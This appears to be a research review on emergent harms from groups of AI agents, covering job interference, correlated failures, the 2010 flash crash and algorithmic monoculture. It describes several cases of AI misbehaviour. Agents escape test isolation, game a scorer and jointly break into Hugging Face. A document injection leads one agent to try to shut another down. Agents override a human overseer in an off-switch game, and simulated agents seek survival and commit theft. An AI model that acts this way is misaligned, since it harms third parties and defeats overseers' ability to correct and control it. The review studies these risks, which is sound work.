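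Some agents in this setting took something like the "fight" option. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, while Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. The score measures the total value of completed jobs, so a user with an unimportant job may well prefer a personal agent to a coordinator that puts the job last. In the two-agent game, both principals lose by fighting, but *Worse Together* mostly shows the weaker result that the group as a whole loses.

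Priorities were also a problem in the software release setting, where teams often merged changes in an order that had little to do with their value. Teams reached 97% of the best possible value, more than the coordinator did, when a lead and all the agents knew the priority order and the lead dropped the least important change at the start. Opus 5 agents did about as well without the lead if they knew the order. These tests had only five runs per scenario.

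At the clinic, an urgent patient could get an appointment only if an agent rebooked a routine patient for another time. For four of the five models, teams without direct messaging did at least as well as teams with it, probably because all the agents could read shared patient notes. Opus 5 agents often had the necessary facts but still booked the urgent patient for a later day instead of moving someone else.

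The most effective instructions told agents not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. These instructions raised Opus 5's success rate across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator's rate was 84.3%, but it doesn't seem to have had these instructions, so the result doesn't show that a team is better than a single agent with equally good instructions.

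In group orders, the agent placing the order often checked out too early. One user might ask for only a side dish, and the request almost always reached that agent, but in a third to a half of cases the agent checked out before reading it. Letting only a lead agent check out did not help, presumably because the lead could also check out too early. The researchers then reran failed Opus 5 episodes, blocking checkout until the agent had read everything. With the block, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% when rerun unchanged, so the block itself added about 27 percentage points.

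Other work reaches similar conclusions. *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), a news article from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, reports that two models working together did worse than one alone. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users* (2026) concludes that the burden of proof is on those who would use several agents. However, a coordinator is not always an option, because it has to see everyone's requests, and strangers or competing firms may have good reasons not to share theirs. Paliskara and colleagues acknowledge that a lead agent may also be unavailable when a multi-agent system arises without a designer.

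The settings resemble things people already do with agents, such as sharing a computing cluster or a group food order, and the researchers chose tasks that a single agent could handle. This makes the results more relevant to deployment than results from an abstract game would be. But every scenario was built to contain a shortage, so the size of the gap can't be used to estimate the gap on an ordinary day when there is enough for everyone. The researchers also used Claude models to judge whether an agent had consent to interfere, without checking those judgments against human ones. They plan to release 74 of their 77 scenarios as a benchmark called MAMUBench, which would let others check their work. Running each scenario once with a team of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens, so this will be expensive.

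### Two weeks with email and a command line

Simulations leave out the complications of real accounts and people. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own email accounts, memory, access to the chat service Discord, and the ability to run commands on a computer. Four agents ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

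Many of the most striking failures needed only one agent and one person. An agent called Ash disabled its own email program to protect a stranger's secret, but the email containing the secret stayed on the provider's server. Ash also gave a list of 124 emails to someone who wasn't its owner. When a researcher changed their display name to the owner's and opened a new private chat, Ash accepted the false identity and deleted its own memory files. These are serious security problems, but they are not emergent harms in the sense used here because they could occur without any interaction between agents.

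In the clearest failure of interaction, a researcher told Ash and another agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question, which gave neither agent a reason to end the conversation. The exchange would have stopped if either had failed to reply, but both followed the instruction and ended up designing a protocol for coordinating with each other that nobody had asked for.

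The preprint of *Agents of Chaos* reports that this lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The web version, which links to the raw logs, instead reports that it lasted about one hour on 8 February, until the agents stopped the scheduled tasks that kept it going. The shorter figure seems more reliable because readers can check it against the logs. The waste was small in either case, since 60,000 tokens is a tiny fraction of what a single experiment in *Worse Together* used.

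An earlier scare shows how hard it can be to tell the two kinds of failure apart. Flux's owner thought the agents were stuck in an endless exchange, panicked and took Flux down. It later turned out that a person had been prompting the agents to continue every few messages.

Other cases combined a weakness in one agent with the effects of contact between agents. A researcher persuaded Ash to follow rules in an online document that the researcher could still edit, then added instructions to shut down other agents. Ash sent Flux manipulative emails to try to shut it down, and shared the document with other agents without being asked, so the problem could spread beyond Ash. In another case, two agents correctly rejected an email claiming that an impostor controlled their owner's accounts. But they then reassured each other based on a reply from the owner's Discord account, which an impostor would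 also have controlled. Contact also had benefits, as when one agent taught another how to download research papers.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures are possible, which takes only one example. Their cases cannot show how common the failures are, because the participants were looking for trouble and the researchers did not record every failed attempt. The set-up also went against the security advice for the agents' software, which is not meant for several users at once. The agents could have acted on their own through scheduled tasks but rarely did. People started most of what happened, so the agents had much less independent contact with each other than the study's two-week length suggests.

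## Correlated failure: similar agents making the same mistake at once

Agents can also cause harm without disagreeing or having any contact, if enough of them make the same mistake at the same time. This is called correlated failure. If one bank's payment agent misreads an invoice, an employee spends an hour correcting the error, but if many banks use the same model and it misreads a new invoice format, they all pay the wrong amounts on the same morning. Testing a single agent gives little warning of this.

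### The same average with a worse bad day

Suppose a company runs 100 agents and each one fails on 1% of days. On average, one agent fails per day, whether or not the failures are related. If the failures are independent, no more than two agents fail on about nine days in ten, and the company can easily cope. If the agents always fail together, all 100 fail on one day in 100, and none fail on the other 99.

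Statisticians measure this with the correlation *ρ*, which is 0 when failures are independent and 1 when all the agents fail together or not at all. If *n* agents each fail with probability *p*, and every pair has the same correlation, the variance of the number of failures is

*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*].

The part before the square brackets is the variance for independent failures. The brackets add the effect of pairs of agents failing together. Each agent can be paired with *n* − 1 others, and each pairing adds *ρ* times the agent's own variance. The square root of the whole expression is the standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance between the number of failures and its average.

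| Correlation | Standard deviation with 100 agents (average: 1 failure) | Standard deviation with 10,000 agents (average: 100 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 1.4 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 4.5 | 445 |
| 1 | 10 | 995 |

The average doesn't change as the correlation rises, so a company that tracks only its error rate will see nothing unusual. In the larger group, even a correlation of 0.01 makes the standard deviation ten times as large, and a correlation that small would be very hard to notice by comparing any two agents.

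The correlation alone is not enough to work out the worst case. A correlation of 0.2 could arise because the 100 agents all depend on the same thing one day in five, and on those days either all fail or none do. All 100 would then fail together on about one day in 500. The same correlation could come from a fault that appears about one day in 21 and disables about 21 agents, with no failures on other days. A company with 30 spare agents could replace all the failed agents in the second case but not in the first.

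### Why copies make the same choice

People who do the same job differ in their training and habits, so they rarely all make the same mistake. Anthropic points out that agents differ only in their model, their context (the text they are working from) and their scaffolding (the software that gives them tools and memory). When all three are similar, agents tend to take very similar actions even if they have many options, though copies don't always act alike because models choose their words with some randomness.

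Matching prices to the penny was one example. In an early version of the experiment in which agents built a fantasy game, 30 agents came online at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in a code repository) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

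In a third test, Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive. More than half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a self-hosting compiler, which translates computer code, including its own. The agents could communicate, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

Most of these choices would be fine if only one agent made them, but they cause trouble when agents share a limited resource. Anthropic also had agents manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, the agents quickly set up background programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted only 117 jobs.

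An agent benefits from making frequent requests only while the others make few. When all the agents make frequent requests, none gains an advantage and the system has to handle the extra traffic. The experiment shows this waste clearly, but it is weaker evidence of lost work because Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs the system could have accepted if the agents had made fewer requests.

A shared environment can have the same effect as a shared model. Anderson notes that many agents at an AI company may work in one code repository, where a single harmful feature could make all of them misbehave. He therefore recommends using a different model to monitor the agents, ideally one from a different family, because a copy of the same model may be vulnerable to the same feature and fail along with them.

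### How the 2010 stock market crash unfolded

Agents that have little in common can still fail together in a cascade, where one agent's reaction becomes the next one's input and passes a disturbance along. The best-known case is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that the Dow Jones index of US shares lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen minutes.

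The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index and was worth about $50,000 at the time. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2014) quotes the report's main findings at length, and FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives its figures for the most intense seconds.

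| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | In an already nervous market, a fund's program starts to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 contracts while the price falls rapidly |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but end up with only about 200 more than before |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, less than 1% of the level that morning, and the exchange pauses trading |
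| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon begins to recover |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | In more than 300 securities, over 20,000 trades take place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its price before the drop |

The selling program was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how long the sale took. This rule is sensible if high volume means many people want to buy.

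High-frequency traders, whose software buys and resells within a very short time, accounted for much of the volume that afternoon. These traders prefer not to hold much. In the published version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues report that the most active ones never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, far too few to absorb the fund's order to sell 75,000. They bought some of what the fund was selling and quickly passed it on, often to each other, which the official report compares to a game of hot potato.

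Passing contracts around raised the volume without bringing in anyone who wanted to keep them. Under the 9% rule, higher volume means faster selling. If 10,000 contracts trade in one minute, the rule means selling 900 in the next. If the same contracts then change hands repeatedly and volume reaches 50,000 a minute, it means selling 4,500, though there may be no more buyers who want to keep them than before.

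Other programs spread the fall to the stock market. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold the corresponding shares. The falling share prices triggered stop-loss orders, instructions to sell once a price drops to a certain level. Aldrich and colleagues cite the consulting company Accenture, whose shares fell from about $40 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later.

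No program had to malfunction for the 2010 Flash Crash to happen. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. These traders had traded in much the same way on the previous three days without visible damage. In the 2014 version of the paper, the researchers conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last available orders at a given price ahead of slower traders.

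### The dispute over its cause

The official account emphasizes the fund's sale, but the exchange's owner, CME Group, objected the next day. It argued that the sale was a legitimate response to bad economic news and that the fund accounted for less than 5% of sales in the three and a half minutes when prices fell fastest (CME Group, 2010). It also pointed out that the fund made more than half of its sales while prices were recovering.

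The 5% figure weakens the simplest feedback explanation. A program that aimed for 9% of volume but made up less than 5% was falling behind the surge in trading, perhaps because it relied on the previous minute's volume. But even a small share of sales can push prices down when hardly anyone is buying. Kirilenko and colleagues also found that, in the minutes before the crash, traders building lasting positions sold, as a group, about 30,000 more contracts than they bought. CME Group's figures are useful, but it had reason to defend both its market and a large customer.

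In 2015, US authorities accused another trader, Navinder Sarao, who worked from London, of contributing to the crash. He had used software for spoofing, which means placing orders he intended to cancel in order to mislead other traders. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports that his orders that day made up 20–29% of all sell orders on display, and that he admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders. He cancelled them at 2:40 p.m. Eastern time, shortly before the steepest fall.

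Aldrich and colleagues think it highly unlikely that he caused the crash. They examined the E-mini's displayed orders millisecond by millisecond and found that orders as far from the current price as his had little or no relationship to later prices. They found the official explanation consistent with the data. They could not rule out that some programs were watching those distant orders and withdrew because of them. Their result is compatible with his admission, because he admitted contributing to an imbalance, which is much less than causing the crash.

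Another possible explanation is that arbitrage between trading venues broke down, so a seller in one venue could reach only the buyers there. Menkveld and Yueshen present evidence for this, which they call suggestive, in another paper called *The Flash Crash*. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, the stocks whose prices first diverged across venues were also the first to crash.

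These explanations are compatible. A large sale in a market with few willing buyers probably caused most of what happened, with the high-frequency traders and the broken links making it worse. How much each factor contributed is still uncertain, because nobody can rerun the day without the fund or without Sarao, and outside researchers don't have the code of the programs involved.

### The same person rejected everywhere

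Correlated mistakes can harm people even if no system breaks down. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies what happens when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole field of one crop.

Suppose 100,000 qualified people apply to the same five employers, and each employer's software wrongly rejects 10% of them. If the five programs make independent mistakes, about one person is rejected by all five. If the employers all use the same model, and it judges each applicant the same way every time, they all reject the same 10,000 people. Each employer wrongly rejects 10,000 people in both cases, so an audit of any one employer would find the same error rate.

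An applicant rejected by one employer through bad luck can normally try another. When employers share a model, the applicant loses this chance and may never learn why. The employers wouldn't learn why either, because each sees only its own decisions.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measured correlated failure by comparing how often all systems fail the same person with how often this would happen by chance. In the example above, these shared failures happen 10,000 times as often as they would by chance. In the researchers' tests, systems that shared training data reliably had more shared failures. Results were mixed for systems that shared a foundation model (a general model that developers adapt to many tasks), and depended largely on how developers adapted it.

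Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that sharing an algorithm can lead to worse hiring overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the method each employer would otherwise use. When two employers hire one after the other from a shared ranking, the first always takes the second's top choice, whereas with separate rankings that candidate is still available if the first employer prefers someone else. A shared ranking can make up for this, but only if it is sufficiently more accurate than the separate ones.

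### How similar different companies' models are

An employer may make many of the same mistakes as its competitors even if it buys its model from a different company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with three wrong options, two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time.

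Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even across companies. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but share more of them. Some of the overlap could come from errors in the tests' answer keys, which would count the same correct answer as a mistake for every model that gave it.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found that models from different companies often gave strikingly similar responses to open-ended requests. Because these requests have no correct answer, the similarity can't be explained by the models all getting it right. Both studies predate today's models, so they don't show whether companies' models have since grown more or less alike.

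### AI agents and financial stability

Central banks worry about correlated failure because financial safety depends on losses not all happening at once. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* that AI could lead firms to take increasingly similar positions and act alike in a crisis. It also warned that a weakness in a widely used model could make many firms misjudge the same risk. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from major economies, reported that most of these authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI use and lacked good data. Without such data, nobody can estimate how correlated the failures would be.

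*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) analyzes this risk mathematically. It measures expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1% of days. Its central result is that when many agents share a model, adding more agents cannot reduce this loss below a certain level. The study, published in August 2026, is preliminary. Nagaraj and Lee work at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, but the views in the study are their own.

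The variance formula shows why. If failures are independent, the standard deviation of the share of agents that fail is about 1 percentage point with 100 agents and 0.1 with 10,000. If the correlation between failures is 0.2, it is about 4.5 percentage points in both cases, because adding agents averages out only the mistakes they don't share.

Nagaraj and Lee also consider contagion, where the connections between agents determine whether a fault dies out or spreads widely. Dividing the agents into separate groups can help contain a fault, but it doesn't by itself remove the floor that comes from the shared model. Agents that defer to one another also amplify harm, and if they defer more under stress, their failures become correlated even without a common fault.

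Shared models also attract attackers. If each additional agent that uses a model makes a successful attack more rewarding but no harder to develop, the risk of all the agents failing together rises with their number. Accidents such as faulty updates don't have this property, because nobody aims them at the largest target.

The study's boldest claim is that detection cannot replace prevention when harm is irreversible. The proof assumes that a reviewer cannot intercept the irreversible action, which makes the conclusion unsurprising. Whether the assumption holds depends on the system. A bank can delay a large transfer until someone checks it, but a trade in a fast market may be complete before anyone sees it.

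Nagaraj and Lee say that their numbers are only illustrative and that fitting the model to real data remains an open problem. The theorem is still a good reason to limit dependence on one model, but a regulator can't use it to determine how much dependence is too much or how high the floor is in today's banks.

### How much variety would help

Agents in the real world will be more varied than those in Anthropic's experiments. They will have different instructions and histories, and many will use other companies' models. Anthropic expects this too, but it still expects agents in the same situation to behave much more alike than people would.

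Using several suppliers can help a lot. Suppose the 100 agents come from five suppliers, 20 from each, and failures have a correlation of 0.2 within a supplier but none between suppliers. The standard deviation falls from 4.5 to about 2.2, and a fault in one supplier's model can disable at most 20 agents. If failures also have a correlation of 0.1 between suppliers, the standard deviation is about 3.6, and much of the benefit is lost. The second case is more realistic given the findings of Kim and colleagues, though their figures are for wrong answers on tests and don't translate directly into a correlation between failures at work.

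Differences in context are a less dependable safeguard against shared mistakes. Two trading agents may have different clients and still receive the same alarming news within the same second. Their contexts then become more similar just when a shared mistake would do the most damage. An average correlation measured over ordinary days would understate the risk of a shared mistake at such times.

The flash crash also shows that variety among programs doesn't by itself prevent a cascade. More than 15,000 accounts traded the E-mini that week, using many different strategies. Some of this variety helped, because Kirilenko and colleagues found that traders who were neither high-frequency traders nor long-term investors absorbed most of the excess selling. Participants who buy when others sell protect a falling market, so five different models that all respond to a fall by selling would not protect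 it.

Companies also have little incentive to use different models from their competitors. A bank that picks a slightly worse model to avoid sharing the best one with its competitors bears the full loss in performance, while much of the benefit goes to the rest of the financial system. Nagaraj and Lee reach a similar result for protection against attacks. When failures can spread between firms, each invests too little in prevention, and the shortfall grows with how far a failure can spread.

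## Groups of agents that behave worse than their members

A group of agents can do things that its members would mostly refuse to do alone, even if each member has passed a safety test by itself. This differs from copies of a model failing together, where each copy makes a mistake it would also make alone.

A property is compositional if a group always has it when every member has it. A machine is made of steel if all its parts are, but it can be heavy even if all its parts are light. Anderson argues that many safety properties of AI agents are, like lightness, not compositional, so a group of agents can lack them even when every member has them.

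Suppose five agents each refuse a certain harmful job 90% of the time, independently of one another. If any willing agent can do the job, the group refuses only when all five refuse, which happens 59% of the time. If all five have to agree, a single refusal stops the job, and the group refuses more than 99.99% of the time. The agents are the same in both cases, and only the rule for combining their decisions differs. (If the agents always decide alike, as copies of one model might, the group refuses 90% of the time under either rule.)

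Groups of agents don't always behave worse than their members, but testing the members isn't enough to predict how the group will behave. One counterexample proves this, though showing how much it matters requires evidence from groups in actual use.

### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that an agent can have a reason of its own to be corrigible if it is unsure what people want.

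Suppose an agent thinks an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or -6 to its principal. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the agent instead waits for a person who knows the true value, who will approve the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, waiting is worth 5 on average.

Waiting is less attractive if the person makes mistakes. In the usual version of the model, the agent's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and a number *β* measures how error-prone the person is. With *β* = 1, the person approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that the agent is willing to wait exactly when

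|*μ*| ≤ *σ*² / 2*β*.

An agent doesn't wait if it is confident in its own estimate or thinks the person is careless. If *σ* and *β* are both 1, the limit is 0.5.

Agrawal and colleagues then add a second agent. Each agent controls one advertising campaign, and a marketing manager oversees both. An agent can launch its campaign without permission, wait for the manager to decide, or scrap it. Each agent expects its own campaign to gain 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the total value is 0.4 times the value of campaign 1 plus 0.6 times the value of campaign 2. The table shows the value agent 1 expects from each combination, followed by the value agent 2 expects.

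| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 scraps** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 scraps its campaign, agent 1 has a higher expected value from waiting (0.49) than from launching (0.48). The same is true for agent 2 if agent 1 scraps its campaign, so each agent is corrigible by itself. But if both wait, the manager might run only campaign 2, and agent 1 expects that campaign to lose money. Agent 1 can prevent this by launching its own campaign, which raises its expected value from 0.39 to 0.41. Agent 2 then does better by launching too (0.10 instead of 0.03). Both agents therefore override the manager, although by their own estimates each would do better if both waited.

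The problem disappears if the values of the two campaigns add up. Agent 2's actions then change the value of all agent 1's options by the same amount, so they can't affect which option is best. Agrawal and colleagues prove that corrigibility then carries over to groups of any size, but even a small departure from additivity can break the result. Suppose running both campaigns brings a bonus of 0.15. An agent that values its own campaign at 0.4 expects to add 0.55 if the other campaign is running. This is above the limit of 0.5, so the agent stops waiting.

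An earlier version of the paper describes a problem that would be easier to fix. Two countries have cyber-defence agents, and each agent gets a payoff of 6 if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act without it. An agent that is sure the other will wait prefers to wait too, so a believable promise to wait would be enough. Such a promise would not solve the advertising example, because agent 1 prefers to launch even if agent 2 is certain to wait.

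The result depends on people making mistakes. If the manager always chose the best option, waiting could never be worse than launching, since it only gives the manager more options. The model also assumes that the agents decide at the same moment, can't communicate, and choose by calculating expected values, which language models may not do. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) had already described special cases in which designers can make several agents corrigible by giving them suitable beliefs. The theory therefore rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show how often real groups of agents would override people.

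### The same model alone and in an organisation

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested the claim by giving the same twelve tasks to a single language model agent and to a team in which copies of the same model had different roles.

In ten of the tasks, a simulated consultancy wrote a business proposal for a client. Each of these tasks was based on a case in which a US federal agency had accused a company of breaking the law. One client was a regional bank that wanted to grow and increase its profits, goals that the lender Countrywide Financial had pursued through discriminatory lending. In the other two tasks, a software team built a news recommender for a site where false stories drew more views, and a treatment policy for a hospital where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging them.

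On average, the teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. In the main results, for Claude Opus 4.1, the single agent's proposals scored 2.92 points higher than the team's on a seven-point ethics scale based on Anthropic's published rules for its models. Part of the gap came from refusals, which received a perfect ethics score and were more common when the agent worked alone, but the gap was still 2.27 points without them. In a task about growing a social media platform, for instance, the single agent averaged 6.53 and the team 3.41.

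Refusals also had less effect in a team. When some agents in the consultancy refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and passed their work to agents that were still willing. This resembles the rule in the example above, which lets any willing agent do the job. Dividing up the work also led agents to concentrate on their own narrow part and lose sight of ethical limits on the whole. Adding a review step was not enough to make teams behave as well as individual agents.

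The comparison is fairly strong evidence because the group and the single agent used the same model. The researchers also told the single agent to simulate a discussion among the same roles, so role-play alone doesn't explain the difference. An AI grader scored the proposals. Human ratings of 74 of them showed the same gap, but correlated only moderately with the grader's scores (0.57).

The study's main weakness is that Shen and colleagues deliberately chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, so a team that is better at pursuing the client's goal will tend to score worse on ethics. Some of the gap may therefore come from greater ability rather than worse judgment. Opus 4.1 is also an old model, and the researchers, most of whom work at Anthropic, don't claim that every model behaves this way.

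### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

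On 8 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and many agents that got stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. Some found a way around their isolation, and one set up a message board. More than 50 agents were using it within a few hours, and by 13 July about 1,200 had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

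The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers the test asked for, but they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had got them. They spent days trying to defeat this check, although as far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not built one.

The agents organised much of this work. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed parts on to others. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own task but would give the others useful information. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer, in one case arguing that the agent had nothing to lose and that hundreds of others would benefit.

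The attack grew out of these projects. On 10 July, an agent posted working Hugging Face login details that it had found exposed online. The agents hoped that data on Hugging Face would reveal how the scorer worked. Early the next day, one agent found a way to extract data from the company's servers. After another agent confirmed on the board that the method worked, hundreds stopped their other work to join in.

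About 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 active on the board during this phase, more than 90% joined quickly. At most about fifty did not, and they did not necessarily object. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the others and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Anderson describes a talk at the Black Hat security conference in which OpenAI showed an agent's reasoning for continuing the attack, which included the words "peers doing it". He knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the attack. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, after the attack had revealed little about the scorer and many agents' runs, including those of the main coordinators, had ended.

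The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. Their data lacked a small part of the communication. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues state that no unmarked removal was important to their conclusions, but acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. The exact counts are therefore uncertain, though errors in them are unlikely to change the main account of what happened.

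### Whether the agents were already misaligned

The group may have had little effect if its members were already willing to misbehave. Anderson notes that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The 1,200 agents on the board were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had started, so the 90% figure mostly describes agents that were ready to cheat, not typical agents. The test conditions also mattered, because OpenAI had switched off its monitoring and was using models that refused fewer hacking requests than usual.

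This explanation accounts better for which agents joined than for what they did afterward. Cheating on a test is much less serious than breaking into another company, and most of the attackers relied on login details and methods that other agents had found. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. There is therefore quite good evidence that the group made its members more capable.

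It is much less clear that the group made the agents more willing. Testing this would require giving the same opportunity to agents that were already cheating but couldn't see what the others were doing, and the incident included no such comparison. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes its training also contributed, because teaching agents to take orders from a coordinating agent made them more likely to defer to other agents.

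Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), who all work for the startup Emergence, describe the company's simulation as a way to study how agents from different model families influence one another over weeks. Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds* reports that ten agents lived in each of five simulated worlds for 15 days, under rules against theft, violence and deception. Four worlds each used a single model, and the fifth used a mixture. Emergence recorded no violence in the world with only Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents, but Claude agents in the mixed world committed theft and intimidation.

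If this result is reliable, badly behaved agents can change how a model behaves when it interacts with them. But there was only one world of each kind, so the difference could have come from a chance event early in the mixed world. The Claude agents there may also have been responding to threats that they never faced among themselves. Emergence's account is not independent either, since the company sells agent systems and its chief executive used the results to argue for an extra layer of safety software.

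The results of the sequel, Emergence World 2, need the same caution. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports that it ran for 16 days in seven worlds, while *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* (Angelo, 2026) counts eight simulations. According to Emergence, agents accepted false information from one another without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. They also looked for ways to survive when they believed that people might end the experiment. According to *Нова притеснителна симулация*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, Emergence had encouraged that belief by planting a false report that lawmakers were preparing to close the agents' world. The company had also given each agent a personality and a goal for its "life", so some of this behavior may have been role-play.

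### How bad behaviour spreads

Besides picking up bad behaviour from a shared code repository or website, agents can also pass it on to one another, as Anderson notes.

Bad ideas can spread between agents much like an infection. Suppose each agent that adopts a bad idea passes it to four others. If 30% of those adopt it, each adopter produces 1.2 new adopters on average, and the idea can keep spreading. A filter that cuts the adoption rate to 15% reduces this number to 0.6, so the spread dies out after reaching an average of 2.5 agents, including the first.

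The same filter is much less effective when agents get an idea from a shared source. If 1,000 agents read the same page, 300 adopt its idea without the filter and 150 with it. Each agent gets the idea directly from the page, so blocking it in one agent doesn't protect the others. Removing the page would work better, if someone notices it and it stays down.

The message board in the Hugging Face incident combined both routes, since agents wrote messages that stayed in one place for newcomers to read. OpenAI once unknowingly cleared the original board, and the agents eventually rebuilt it. Anderson also describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate runs.

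Research on these risks is at an early stage. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues studied ideas that spread by themselves among language-model agents. Anderson reports that they found the risks easy to mitigate at present. He adds that this may be partly because the kinds of ideas that would spread in a real group of agents are hard to simulate.

Filtering also requires knowing what to look for. Anderson cites work by Weckbecker and colleagues (2026) on spread through subliminal associations, where text can influence a model without openly stating the idea it passes on. He expects this kind of spread to be much harder to filter or monitor. For example, a filter that blocks messages proposing an attack might miss a message that looks unrelated but makes the agent reading it more likely to join one.

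### When agents trust each other too much or too little

How far a bad idea spreads also depends on how readily agents believe each other. Anthropic tested this by having an agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based only on reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the agent could catch the liar by noticing contradictions, but nobody warned it that a scout might be unreliable.

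Newer models did better. As the scouts lied more often, the share of correct decisions fell to about 62% for the Sonnet models but stayed near 85% for Mythos 5. The scouts were scripted, so the test doesn't show how well an agent would do against a liar that adapts, for instance by telling the truth until an important decision.

In another experiment, the agents needed to trust a member who disagreed with the rest. Groups of four had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but individual members knew other facts that should have decided the choice. For example, everyone might know that one candidate has the better degree and references, while only one member knows that this candidate lied about a previous job. The group will choose well only if that member shares this fact and the others take it into account.

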